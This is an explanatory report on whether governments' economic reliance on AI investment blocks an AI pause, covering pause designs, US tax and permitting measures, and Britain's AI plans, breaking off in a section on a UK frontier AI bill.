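# How government reliance on AI investment affects the politics of an AI pause

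## What an AI pause is, and why economic reliance might prevent one

An AI pause is a temporary halt to some AI activity, imposed by one government or agreed on by several. The best-known call for one came in March 2023, when more than 1,000 business leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not stop, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, but no government did. Since then, AI has become a large part of US business investment and stock-market wealth, and governments have included it in their plans for growth. One explanation for the absence of a pause is that a government that relies on AI for growth, household wealth and tax revenue would suffer politically for stopping it. Officials who oppose a pause make this claim, called the dependence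 argument, and so do researchers who want a pause to remain possible. Whether it holds depends on which activity is stopped and which government stops it.

### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies build these models through training, in which software adjusts billions or trillions of numerical settings until the model performs well on large bodies of data. Inference is running the finished model for users. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Inference also fills data centres, because serving millions of users takes many copies of the model. A government could still, in principle, stop training and allow inference to continue.

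Compute is the chips and data centres that do this work. Engineers also use the word for the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the total FLOP used in a training run as a key factor in what the model can do, and proposes a "pause button" that would block runs above a set limit.

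Capital expenditure is company spending on lasting assets, in this case chips, buildings and power equipment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, expects the biggest American technology companies to spend roughly $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, about 2% of US GDP. Economists measure a spending category's contribution to growth as the percentage points of GDP growth they attribute to it. This contribution depends on how much the spending changes, so a category that is small relative to the whole economy can still supply much of a year's growth if it rises fast. Imported equipment complicates the calculation because statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP.

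Share prices also affect the economy through the wealth effect, the change in household spending that follows a change in the value of household assets. Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, says the standard estimate is about two cents of spending for each dollar of stock-market wealth.

### Four measures that people call a pause

Politicians and journalists apply the word "pause" to measures that would stop quite different things.

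| Measure | Training of frontier models | Inference for users | Building of data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to training above a compute threshold | Stops | Continues | May continue |
| Slowdown | Continues at a lower pace | Continues | May continue |
| Limit on new data centres or chips | Continues on existing compute | Continues on existing compute | Stops or shrinks |
| Shutdown of AI services | Stops too if operators switch off the chips | Stops | Loses most of its purpose |

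*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed design for the training halt, in the form of a draft treaty for a coalition led by the US and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in use when the paper was written, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the upper limit. The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^24 in a little over two years.

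Existing AI systems would stay in use under this treaty. Any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors could check that the owner was running old models and not training new ones. The halt might last decades, compared with the six months proposed in the 2023 letter, and Scher and colleagues concede that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

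A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development without a halt. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and Elon Musk asked for one in September 2026, and President Trump rejected it within days (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Barnett argues that a government would need much the same monitoring of chips to slow AI as to halt it. However, slowing and halting can have different effects on safety. In the mathematical model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a pause holds a laboratory at one level of capability while the available compute keeps growing, so the laboratory can catch up afterwards. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause lowers total risk if it starts early and raises it if it starts after about the thirteenth month. The prospect of catching up also affects investment, because a company that expects to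 resume training in a year has reason to keep building data centres in the meantime. It has much less reason to do so if the halt may last for decades.

Limits on data centres have gone furthest in the US Congress. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws on matters including the safety of AI products, workers' share of the gains and electricity bills. The bill covers any site that develops or operates AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. It would also ban exporting computing hardware for AI use to countries without comparable laws. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House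 Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

The construction ban would not prohibit training or inference in data centres that already operate. Yet the press release *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". How far such a limit would slow frontier AI is open to dispute. Praveen Agrawal, who runs the Indian business of the bank OakNorth, told NDTV in *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* that capacity already under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028. His reasoning fits a limit on new permits better than the Sanders bill, which would also halt work on half-built sites because it says construction may not "commence or proceed".

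A shutdown of AI services is the most drastic of the four and has the fewest advocates. Barnett describes it as a last resort for states that do not trust each other's monitoring, in which they would power off or disconnect their AI chips and let rival inspectors confirm it. That would end the economic benefits of inference. Neither the draft treaty nor the Sanders bill would require a shutdown, but some warnings about the cost of a "pause" make sense only if the speaker means one.

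### David Sacks's version of the argument

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has made the dependence argument most bluntly. In November 2025 he wrote on X that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession, adding, "We can't afford to go backwards." According to Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* (2025), he cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that AI investment made up nearly half of US GDP in the first half of 2025. The figure must refer to GDP growth, since even the larger spending of 2026 is about 2% of GDP. Some readers took the post as a plea for public money, and a day later Sacks said he opposed any bailout of AI companies.

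He went further in May 2026, after leaving the post. He granted that AI polled badly but said that growth did not, and that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He claimed that AI had supplied 75% of GDP growth in the first quarter. *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) shows that official figures yield such a share if investment in computers, software and research is counted as AI spending.

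Sacks warned in November about a reversal in investment and in May about a stop to progress, which are different events. A halt to frontier training would stop much of the progress, but companies could still finish their data centres and sell inference from existing models, so the spending behind the growth figures might continue. His May claim holds for a training halt only if investors would lose interest in data centres once they stopped expecting better models.

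That is plausible, and Barnett, who works at an institute that favours a halt, describes an economic mechanism similar to the one Sacks describes. He writes that investors will commit large sums on the assumption that AI capabilities will keep improving, and that the most visible drawbacks of restraint will grow as AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life. He still thinks the risks of continuing would probably outweigh those drawbacks, and he recommends that any restraint allow inference on existing systems to continue, because that would reduce the drawbacks.

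### The five premises, and what would count against them

Set out in full, the dependence argument has five premises:

1. Governments have made AI a growth strategy.
2. Growth, household wealth and public revenue now rest on AI.
3. A pause would cut them.
4. Politicians avoid losses of this kind.
5. This is why governments have not paused.

For the United States, the claim about strategy is easy to support. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the White House's annual Economic Report of the President, says that AI promises "significant boosts to productivity and growth" (productivity is output per hour worked). Data & Society (2026), a research institute critical of the policy, says the federal government reduces the risk of building data centres, opens foreign markets to American AI infrastructure and buys stakes in key suppliers. A counterexample would be a government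 that has an AI plan but doesn't back it with money or legislation, or one that pursues AI for military reasons and would continue even without the hoped-for growth.

A government's AI strategy, though, describes gains it hopes for, while its dependence on AI consists of what it would lose, such as construction jobs, share values and tax receipts that exist now. The White House chapter concerns long-run gains and includes the caution that not every AI investment will be profitable. If a pause delayed those gains, voters would miss out on income they have never had. A government may have an ambitious strategy even if AI contributes almost nothing to its economy, or may collect tax from a boom it did nothing to bring about. A halt to training would first affect the hoped-for gains, while a ban on building data centres would affect current spending.

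Evidence that governments depend on AI investment has to come from national accounts, household balance sheets and budgets. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that AI capital expenditure and the consumer spending that follows from higher share prices together add over a percentage point to US growth. A high import share would weaken the case for dependence, because money spent on foreign chips supports output abroad. Jason Furman, a US economist, thinks about 75% of data-centre investment is imported and that the boom adds 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points to growth, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs*. That is a substantial share of US growth, which is around 2%, but well short of three-quarters of it. Outside the US, a government would not be dependent if its growth and tax receipts barely changed when AI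 spending did.

Whether a pause would cut growth and wealth depends on the kind of pause. Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, told Salon (2026) that a moratorium on data-centre construction could seriously affect the US economy. Investors reacted as if they agreed. NDTV reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5% in one day when Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections and fears of data-centre curbs spread. The damage would be smaller if workers and capital moved quickly to other uses. *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (Yglesias, 2026) argues that the resources now in AI would not otherwise sit idle.

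The argument would also weaken if the losses were real but bearable. Bivens estimates that if share values fell by $10 trillion and households cut spending by two cents for each dollar lost, they would spend about $200 billion less, or 0.65% of GDP. He calls this a heavy drag on growth, though probably not enough to push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. The recession Sacks warns of would therefore need a further cause, such as a collapse in investment itself or a chain of defaults among the companies that borrowed to build.

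Political scientists have long studied how far governments defer to business because they need its investment. Some politicians seek or keep office while proposing limits on AI, which is some evidence against the claim that politicians avoid losing such investment. The Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV reported in *Trump acuză democrații pentru prăbușirea burselor* that Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas in November 2026, wants data-centre activity stopped until the state has rules to protect residents. By March 2026, more than 100 local communities had enacted moratoriums, according to a count by Sanders's office. These cases concern data centres, where residents bear costs such as higher electricity bills and can see what a halt would spare them. They are weak evidence about a training halt, whose costs would reach voters mostly through share prices. Trump blamed the Democrats for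 the November fall in the markets, which suggests he expects voters to care about it.

The last premise is causal, and it is the hardest to establish because a government can depend on AI and refuse a pause for some other reason. One possible reason is rivalry with China. Sacks told CBS News in September 2026 that if America paused all development the Chinese "will race ahead" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Trump has repeatedly given the same reason for rejecting international rules, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Another possible reason is disbelief in the danger. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

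Three kinds of evidence would help distinguish these explanations: governments with little AI investment that refuse just as firmly, refusals of measures that would cost almost nothing, and refusals that came before the investment. The response to the 2023 letter is an example of the third. Governments declined to impose a six-month halt that year, and the economist Jared Bernstein, in a discussion reported by IBTimes UK, counts more than $1 trillion of capital expenditure by the AI industry since 2024. Reliance on that scale cannot explain the 2023 refusal, though it may have hardened later ones.

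Sacks's conduct fits the dependence argument imperfectly. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that when the AI companies asked for a slowdown in September 2026, he replied that they did not need Washington's permission. Perhaps he did not expect them to act. But a voluntary slowdown would cost the economy as much as a compulsory one of the same size, so an adviser concerned above all with growth would have had reason to talk them out of it.

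## The United States: AI in economic policy since 2024

Since 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and then Donald Trump have promoted the building of AI data centres. Both cited national security as well as economic reasons, which complicates the premise that the US government has made AI a growth strategy. Their measures bind the government to different degrees, from a plan without legal force to a permanent change in tax law.

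### Biden's infrastructure order

In September 2024 the Biden White House set up a task force to speed up data-centre projects, and on 24 October Biden signed a national security memorandum on keeping the American lead in AI. On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, he signed his main infrastructure measure, the executive order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It required the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites on federal land that companies could lease for frontier data centres. The target was to have the centres operating by the end of 2027.

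Biden's stated reasons were, first, military capabilities, intelligence, cybersecurity and keeping powerful systems away from adversaries, and second, economic competitiveness. He also required that AI companies pay for the data centres and their power supply, that new clean generation match the added demand, and that consumers' electricity prices not rise.

The order defined a frontier data centre as one that could develop a model about as good as the best of its time, and Biden's declared aim was for such models to "continue to be built here in the United States". A halt to frontier training would have defeated that aim.

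### The AI Action Plan

Trump replaced Biden's policy on 23 July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), his administration's main statement of AI strategy, promises "a new golden age of human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The administration expects data-centre construction to create high-paying jobs and AI-driven discoveries to raise living standards. The plan gives no forecast or target for GDP growth.

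The plan does not explicitly rank economic and security aims. Its introduction predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "reap broad economic and military benefits", and in the opening quotation Trump calls technological dominance "a national security imperative". The president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser, signed the introduction, but the Treasury Secretary did not. In *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, Ford (2025) reads the plan as treating AI dominance as a foundation of national security.

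The administration's recommendations on issues where the two aims conflict are better evidence. The policy database AGORA reproduces them in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). American chip companies would earn more if they could sell freely to China, yet the administration called for stricter export controls, including technical checks on where advanced chips are and new limits on parts for chip-making machines. It also wanted to keep adversaries' technology out of American data centres, which may make them more expensive to build. These recommendations put security ahead of commerce, but the administration has been less consistent in practice, since it later licensed some chip sales to China in return for a share of the revenue.

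The administration told agencies to find and repeal federal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding. It also wanted to stop power stations from closing early, have large users manage their power consumption when the grid is under strain, and connect new sources such as nuclear and geothermal plants sooner. The plan contrasts American generating capacity, which it describes as stagnant since the 1970s, with China's rapid expansion of its grid.

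The administration also conceded that the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood. It recommended researching the problem and having the government test frontier models for dangers such as help with making biological weapons, but none of its recommendations would limit training.

The administration wrote that slow adoption, particularly in large organisations, was a bigger obstacle to realising AI's potential than the supply of models, and it gave health care as an example. If that is right, much of the promised growth could come from existing models and would remain possible if frontier training were halted. A halt might still delay some of that growth, because more reliable models could persuade hesitant organisations to adopt AI sooner.

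### Permits, federal land and Stargate

On the day the plan appeared, Trump also signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, and large projects that supply them, such as power plants, transmission lines and chip factories. These supply projects can qualify if, for example, the sponsor has committed at least $500 million.

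The order would shorten the approval process at several points. Federal agencies must normally study the environmental effects of projects they approve or fund, but they can exempt types of work that rarely do significant harm. Trump gave agencies ten days to identify existing exemptions that might help data centres, and told the White House's environmental council to coordinate new ones. Federal funding can trigger a review, but agencies are to presume that aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not. Projects that still need a full review can get a published timetable. For endangered species, officials are to assess ten years of typical construction together rather than site by site.

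Like Biden, Trump offered federal land. The Interior and Energy departments are to authorise construction on suitable sites, and the Defense Department may lease land on military bases. But Trump dropped Biden's clean power requirements and reversed the principle that companies should pay for everything. He told the Commerce Department to organise financial support, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, in which a buyer commits in advance to buy a project's output.

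Stargate, the best-known American data-centre project, began as a private venture. On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump announced it at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the software company Oracle. The companies planned to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Trump offered help with electricity supply and permits, but the money was to come from the companies and their backers.

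The announcement therefore committed the government to very little. But it associated Trump personally with the investment, and because he has presented the construction as an early success of his term, he would find it awkward to stop it. A limit on training would be less awkward for him if construction continued.

### Tax write-offs for investment

The most expensive federal measure that helps AI companies is a tax break for business investment in general. When a company buys equipment, it must normally spread the deduction from its taxable income over several years. For a $1,000 server, it would deduct $200 in the first year, $320 in the second and the remaining $480 over the following four. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Trump signed on 4 July 2025, lets the company deduct the full $1,000 in the first year. At the corporate tax rate of 21%, this raises the first-year tax saving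 from $42 to $210.

The company has no deductions left for that server in later years, so its total deductions stay the same, and it gains by paying tax later. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation (2025) calls this a timing benefit and estimated at enactment that it would reduce federal receipts by $362.7 billion across all industries between 2025 and 2034. PYMNTS's *Amazon Leverages New Tax Laws to Fuel AI Buildout* reports a similar defence from Amazon, which said that the faster deductions do not change the tax it ultimately pays.

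A company whose investment rises every year, though, keeps replacing old deductions with new ones and can postpone the tax for as long as the boom lasts. Gardner (2026), in *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*, calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla paid federal income tax equal to 4.9% of their US profits for 2025. He thinks the new law probably accounts for much of the $51 billion they saved. A ban on building data centres would stop the new deductions, so the companies would pay more tax for a time, provided their profits held up.

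The benefit is much larger for chips and servers than for the buildings that house them. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates the share of a new investment's return that is paid in tax over the investment's life. The law cut that share from 10.8% to 3.3% for corporate equipment, but only from 22.2% to 22.1% for commercial buildings. It also restored the immediate deduction of research costs. The rate on corporate research, which was already negative and so amounted to a subsidy, fell from −28.5% to −47.2%. Companies that develop models therefore benefit as well as those that build data centres.

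The Congressional Research Service expects the law's changes to raise business investment by an average of only about 1.4% across the economy. The effect should be larger for companies that buy mostly equipment, but the estimate still suggests that AI companies would have made most of their investments without the write-offs.

Congress also did not design the break for AI. Brosy's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* traces the law's main business provisions to the tax cuts of 2017, years before the present boom. Technology companies claimed 13.1% of all such deductions in 2022, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation. Faler's *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (2026) reports that the big data-centre operators are now using the break heavily. The write-offs are strong evidence that the government subsidises AI investment, but only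 weak evidence that it meant to.

The tax code also favours borrowing, because companies can deduct the interest they pay. The Congressional Research Service estimates an effective tax rate of −21.2% on equipment that a corporation finances entirely with debt, compared with 9.3% when shareholders provide the money. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* warns that this encourages companies to borrow for data centres and so raises financial risks. More borrowing would also raise the cost of a construction ban, or of a long training halt that reduced demand for compute, because lenders as well as shareholders could take losses.

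### The order against state AI laws

The Action Plan had already criticised state regulation. On 11 December 2025 Trump went further with *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order against state AI laws that he considers too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by decree, so the order works through lawsuits, federal money and a request to Congress:

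- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list are to lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, as far as the law allows, and other agencies are to consider similar conditions for their grants.
- Two advisers, one of them Sacks, were to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

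Trump justified the order by citing a race with adversaries and the "trillions of dollars of investments" he credited to his policies. Sacks gave similar reasons at Davos on 21 January 2026. He said that America might lose the race because of 1,200 different state AI laws, and he criticised Senator Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centres as part of a "fit of pessimism" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*).

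Yet the order makes an exception for the kind of limit Sanders wants, if a state imposes it. The draft federal law must not override state rules on AI compute and data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms, so a state could still stop data-centre construction under the law Trump asked for. The exception does not bind the task force, which could still sue the state. The order has no exception for state rules on how companies develop frontier models, so a state that tried to halt training would be more exposed to federal override, unless it could present its limit as a rule about compute.

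### What officials promised

Officials have raised hopes of faster growth, sounder public finances and lower interest rates. Trump has said his policies as a whole could double the economy's trend growth rate of about 2%. By October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was arguing that higher productivity, which the administration expects from AI, could repair the public finances without the full pain of large spending cuts. Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh had said rising productivity might restrain inflation and allow lower interest rates.

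Bessent's claim is the strongest support for the dependence argument, because voters would notice spending cuts or tax rises. If a government plans to avoid these through AI-driven growth, a pause that delayed that growth would bring a painful budget decision nearer. This would be true even of a training halt that did not affect any data centres, provided the extra productivity depended on better models.

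Evidence for the promised gains was still thin in late October 2026. Output per hour had risen strongly in some recent quarters, but the figures are volatile and some officials thought the increase came too early for AI to have caused it. The Congressional Budget Office expected the economy's sustainable growth rate to settle at about 1.8%. Interest rates had not fallen as hoped either. With inflation at 3.7%, the Federal Reserve was keeping them high, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As vote nears, Trump’s AI gamble fuels economic uncertainty*. Warsh himself had acknowledged that the timing of the gains was still uncertain.

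### Policies that hinder AI investment

Some of Trump's other policies make AI more expensive to develop. The Los Angeles Times reports that tariffs have raised the cost of imported chips, servers, networking equipment, metals and electrical components. Visa restrictions make it harder for AI companies to hire foreign specialists, and large federal deficits have pushed up the long-term interest rates they pay. The Supreme Court has struck down some of the tariffs, but the administration plans to replace them under other laws.

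Trump evidently values domestic manufacturing and lower immigration enough to accept somewhat more expensive data centres. This counts against the strongest version of the premise, in which growth from AI overrides other aims, because an administration that put AI investment above everything else would have exempted it from these costs. But it is poor evidence that he would accept a halt, because companies have kept building despite the tariffs and could not do so under a construction ban.

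### Which measures commit the government

Most of these measures would be easy to undo.

| Measure | Legal form | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Policy goals | A new plan |
| Faster permits and federal land | Executive order | A new order, though signed leases and loan guarantees would remain |
| Investment write-offs | Permanent tax law | An act of Congress |
| Stargate | Private investment | Nothing to repeal |
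| Action against state AI laws | Executive order | A new order |

The law firm McDermott Will & Emery describes the Action Plan as "nonbinding policy goals" in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*. Executive orders have legal force within the government but may not last long. Biden's order on AI safety lasted less than 15 months and his infrastructure order about six months, according to the dates in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Trump's permitting order includes a standard clause that gives companies no right to enforce it, so they could not sue merely because a later president withdrew it.

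When Trump revoked Biden's infrastructure order, he removed the conditions on power and labour but kept the plan to lease federal land for AI data centres. Despite their many other disagreements, both administrations wanted the centres built quickly. This continuity supports the premise that the government relies on AI investment better than any single measure does. But it doesn't establish that the prospect of growth was the reason, because both presidents also cited national security.

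The write-offs are harder to reverse because Congress would have to act. They have shrunk before, when the 2017 version began to phase down in 2023 under its own terms. Senate Democrats have also begun to question the benefit, and in September 2026 they asked Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft how much the law had saved them on AI spending (Almazora, 2026, *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft*). Repeal would raise revenue and, if the Congressional Research Service is right, reduce total investment only slightly. A pause would not require repeal, because the law rewards companies for investing but does not oblige the government to let them build or train anything.

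Loan guarantees and offtake agreements would commit the government more firmly. If the Commerce Department guaranteed a developer's loan and Congress then banned the construction, taxpayers might have to repay the lender. Under an offtake agreement, a halt to training could leave the government paying for computing power or electricity it no longer needed. That risk would be smaller if the data centre could switch to inference, which already qualifies for support under the permitting order.

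## The United Kingdom and the European Union: AI plans in slow-growing economies

Britain attracts far less AI investment than the United States, but its government needs faster growth more urgently. Productivity has grown slowly since the 2008 financial crisis. The International Monetary Fund's staff assessment, *United Kingdom* (2025), forecast growth of 1.2% for 2025 and put medium-term potential growth at only 1.4%, citing weak productivity.

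Slow growth makes budgets harder to balance. Tax receipts rise with incomes and profits, while an ageing population needs more health care and pensions whether or not the economy grows. The Labour government elected in July 2024 also had little fiscal headroom, the margin by which forecasters expect a government to meet its own budget rules. It could raise taxes or cut services, both of which voters dislike, or try to speed up growth. AI was attractive because private companies would pay for most of the data centres.

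In *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State*, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Labour prime minister, calculated that growth from AI could bring in up to £40 billion a year in extra tax within a decade and £100 billion by 2040. That would offset all the additional pressure on the budget up to 2040. The calculation assumes that companies adopt AI rapidly, and the institute called the timing of the gains highly uncertain.

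Prime Minister Keir Starmer was more confident. When a journalist asked him in January 2025 about further spending cuts and how soon AI would affect productivity, he said he expected an effect in much less than five to ten years, the BBC reported. Like US Treasury Secretary Bessent, he was offering AI as part of the answer to a budget problem.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Within days of the 2024 election, the government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write a national AI plan. According to ITPro's *UK government launches AI ‘action plan’ to drive national adoption*, he was to report in September, and a new AI Opportunities Unit would carry out his recommendations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published all 50 of them on 13 January 2025 as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Starmer promised to take all 50 forward, but in its detailed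 response DSIT only partly agreed with some, such as easier visas for graduates of leading foreign universities.

Clifford wrote that AI could be the government's "single biggest lever" for achieving its aims, especially growth. He found it hard to imagine how Britain could have the highest sustained growth in the G7, a group of rich democracies, without AI. Because of the "tight fiscal situation", he wanted public money and planning reform to attract private capital. He also mentioned national security, but gave military rivalry much less weight than the White House did in its plan six months later. The British plan is therefore clearer evidence than the American one that a government has made AI a growth strategy.

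The recommendations cover infrastructure, data, skills and regulation, the use of AI across the economy, and support for British AI companies. A halt to frontier training would affect some of these more than others. Clifford expected large benefits from today's systems "even if AI progress slows", so he did not think all the growth depended on better models. But he also wanted Britain to be a home for frontier companies, and described this as a bet that would succeed if capabilities kept advancing. A halt would remove much of the benefit he expected from that bet, though an international halt would not cause Britain to fall behind other countries.

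The government's main measure for data centres is AI Growth Zones, where it offers developers faster planning approval and better access to electricity, often on former industrial land. DSIT chose Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first zone. It sought a private partner to build a data centre there with an initial capacity of 100 megawatts and up to 500 later. A halt to frontier training would not necessarily defeat the purpose of the zones, but a ban on building data centres would.

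Clifford recommended expanding the government's AI computing capacity for public research at least twentyfold by 2030. He expected a pound spent on chips to buy eight times as much computing by then, so the expansion would require much less than a twentyfold increase in spending. But he also assumed that AI's compute requirements would grow fourfold a year. At that rate they would rise about a thousandfold in five years, and a twentyfold expansion would leave public researchers further behind the companies at the frontier.

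### Where the productivity figure came from

In the press release for the plan, the UK government (2025) cited an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year and valued the gain at an average of £47 billion a year over a decade. The estimate probably comes from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2024. According to Bloomberg's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024), the IMF gave a range of 0.9% to 1.5% a year for Britain and 0.1% to 0.8% for the world.

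The government therefore chose the top of the range. If hours worked did not change, an extra 1.5 percentage points a year would more than double the 1.4% potential growth rate and make the economy about 16% larger after ten years. IMF staff evidently did not count on this in May 2025, since they forecast that potential growth would stay at 1.4%.

In a later IMF paper, *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) conclude that Britain is well placed to benefit from AI because so much of its economy consists of highly skilled services. But they find bottlenecks in infrastructure, finance, regulation, skills and trade. In their model, halving regulatory constraints and training more people in AI would together increase the gains in output by two-thirds.

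That result gives ministers an economic reason to avoid burdensome rules. But the model describes how companies adopt AI, so it applies mainly to rules on using AI and has little relevance to a halt to frontier training.

### What Britain has built

In January 2026 the UK government reported in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* that it had met 38 of its 50 commitments. Meeting some of these was easier than getting data centres up and running. The report lists the designation of five growth zones as an achievement, and moving them "from designation to delivery" as one of the tasks ahead.

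The investment totals are hard to compare. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (2026), the Technology Secretary credited four zones with £100 billion of investment. The progress report, published the next day, listed a much smaller sum for five zones, and the government's accompanying infographic listed a third total for all pledges since the plan began.

| Amount | What the government said it was | Date |
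|---|---|---|
| £14 billion | Commitments by technology companies at the plan's launch | 13 January 2025 |
| £100 billion | Investment that four growth zones would help generate | 28 January 2026 |
| £28.2 billion | Investment generated by five growth zones | 29 January 2026 |
| £68 billion | All investment pledged since January 2025 | 29 January 2026 |

Kendall may have included later phases of construction that the progress report left out. None of these sums measures what companies had built. The smaller figure for the zones came with a claim of more than 15,000 jobs, or up to about £1.9 million of investment per job. If a construction ban stopped the projects, the loss of investment would look much larger than the loss of jobs.

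The government made more progress on public computing. It opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, in July 2025, and national AI capacity rose that year from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP here means a billion billion calculations per second). The target for 2030 is 420, so 95% of the planned capacity was still to come. Kendall also lowered expectations, saying that Britain should not try to "outrun the US or China" on data centres, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) questioned whether infrastructure was keeping up with the money British AI companies had raised.

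Even this modest public programme would conflict with a strict halt to training. At full theoretical speed, 21 exaFLOPs of capacity would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about 13 hours, and 420 exaFLOPs would reach it in 40 minutes. Real training runs are slower, but British researchers would still reach the limit soon.

### The technology deal with the United States

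Much of the promised money is American. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, he and Starmer signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. At the same time, American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain, most of it from Microsoft. In December the US suspended the deal over trade disputes, including one about Britain's tax on digital services. The companies' investment plans were separate from the agreement, so the suspension did not by itself cancel them.

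The deal gives Britain another reason for caution about a pause. If Britain stopped American companies from building data centres, it could lose the investment and provoke the US government, which has already used technology cooperation as leverage in a trade dispute. Hansen argues in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, an article in the left-wing magazine *Chartist*, that the deal sealed a policy of light regulation designed to please large technology companies. The timing fits his reading, but he does not show that Washington made weak regulation a condition of the deal.

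### The plan under Andy Burnham

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. His government has continued several of the plan's programmes while putting more emphasis on security and on reducing reliance on foreign technology. In September it announced a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*. In October Chancellor John Healey added £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies, and £120 million to the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests frontier models. Officials have also continued work on AI adoption, and in November they updated the industry plans collected in the Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026).

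Growth is still one of the stated aims. Healey promised to spread "the benefits of AI-enabled growth", and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justified the security spending partly by saying it would give investors confidence. On that view, safety measures help growth. This makes it easier for a government that relies on AI to fund model testing, but a halt to construction would be harder to defend in the same way.

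### The frontier AI bill

The British government has also failed to pass the AI law it promised. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Such a law would have regulated frontier AI without pausing it. When Starmer accepted Clifford's plan in January 2025, DSIT promised to consult on the legislation that spring and to give what was then called the AI Safety Institute a basis in law.

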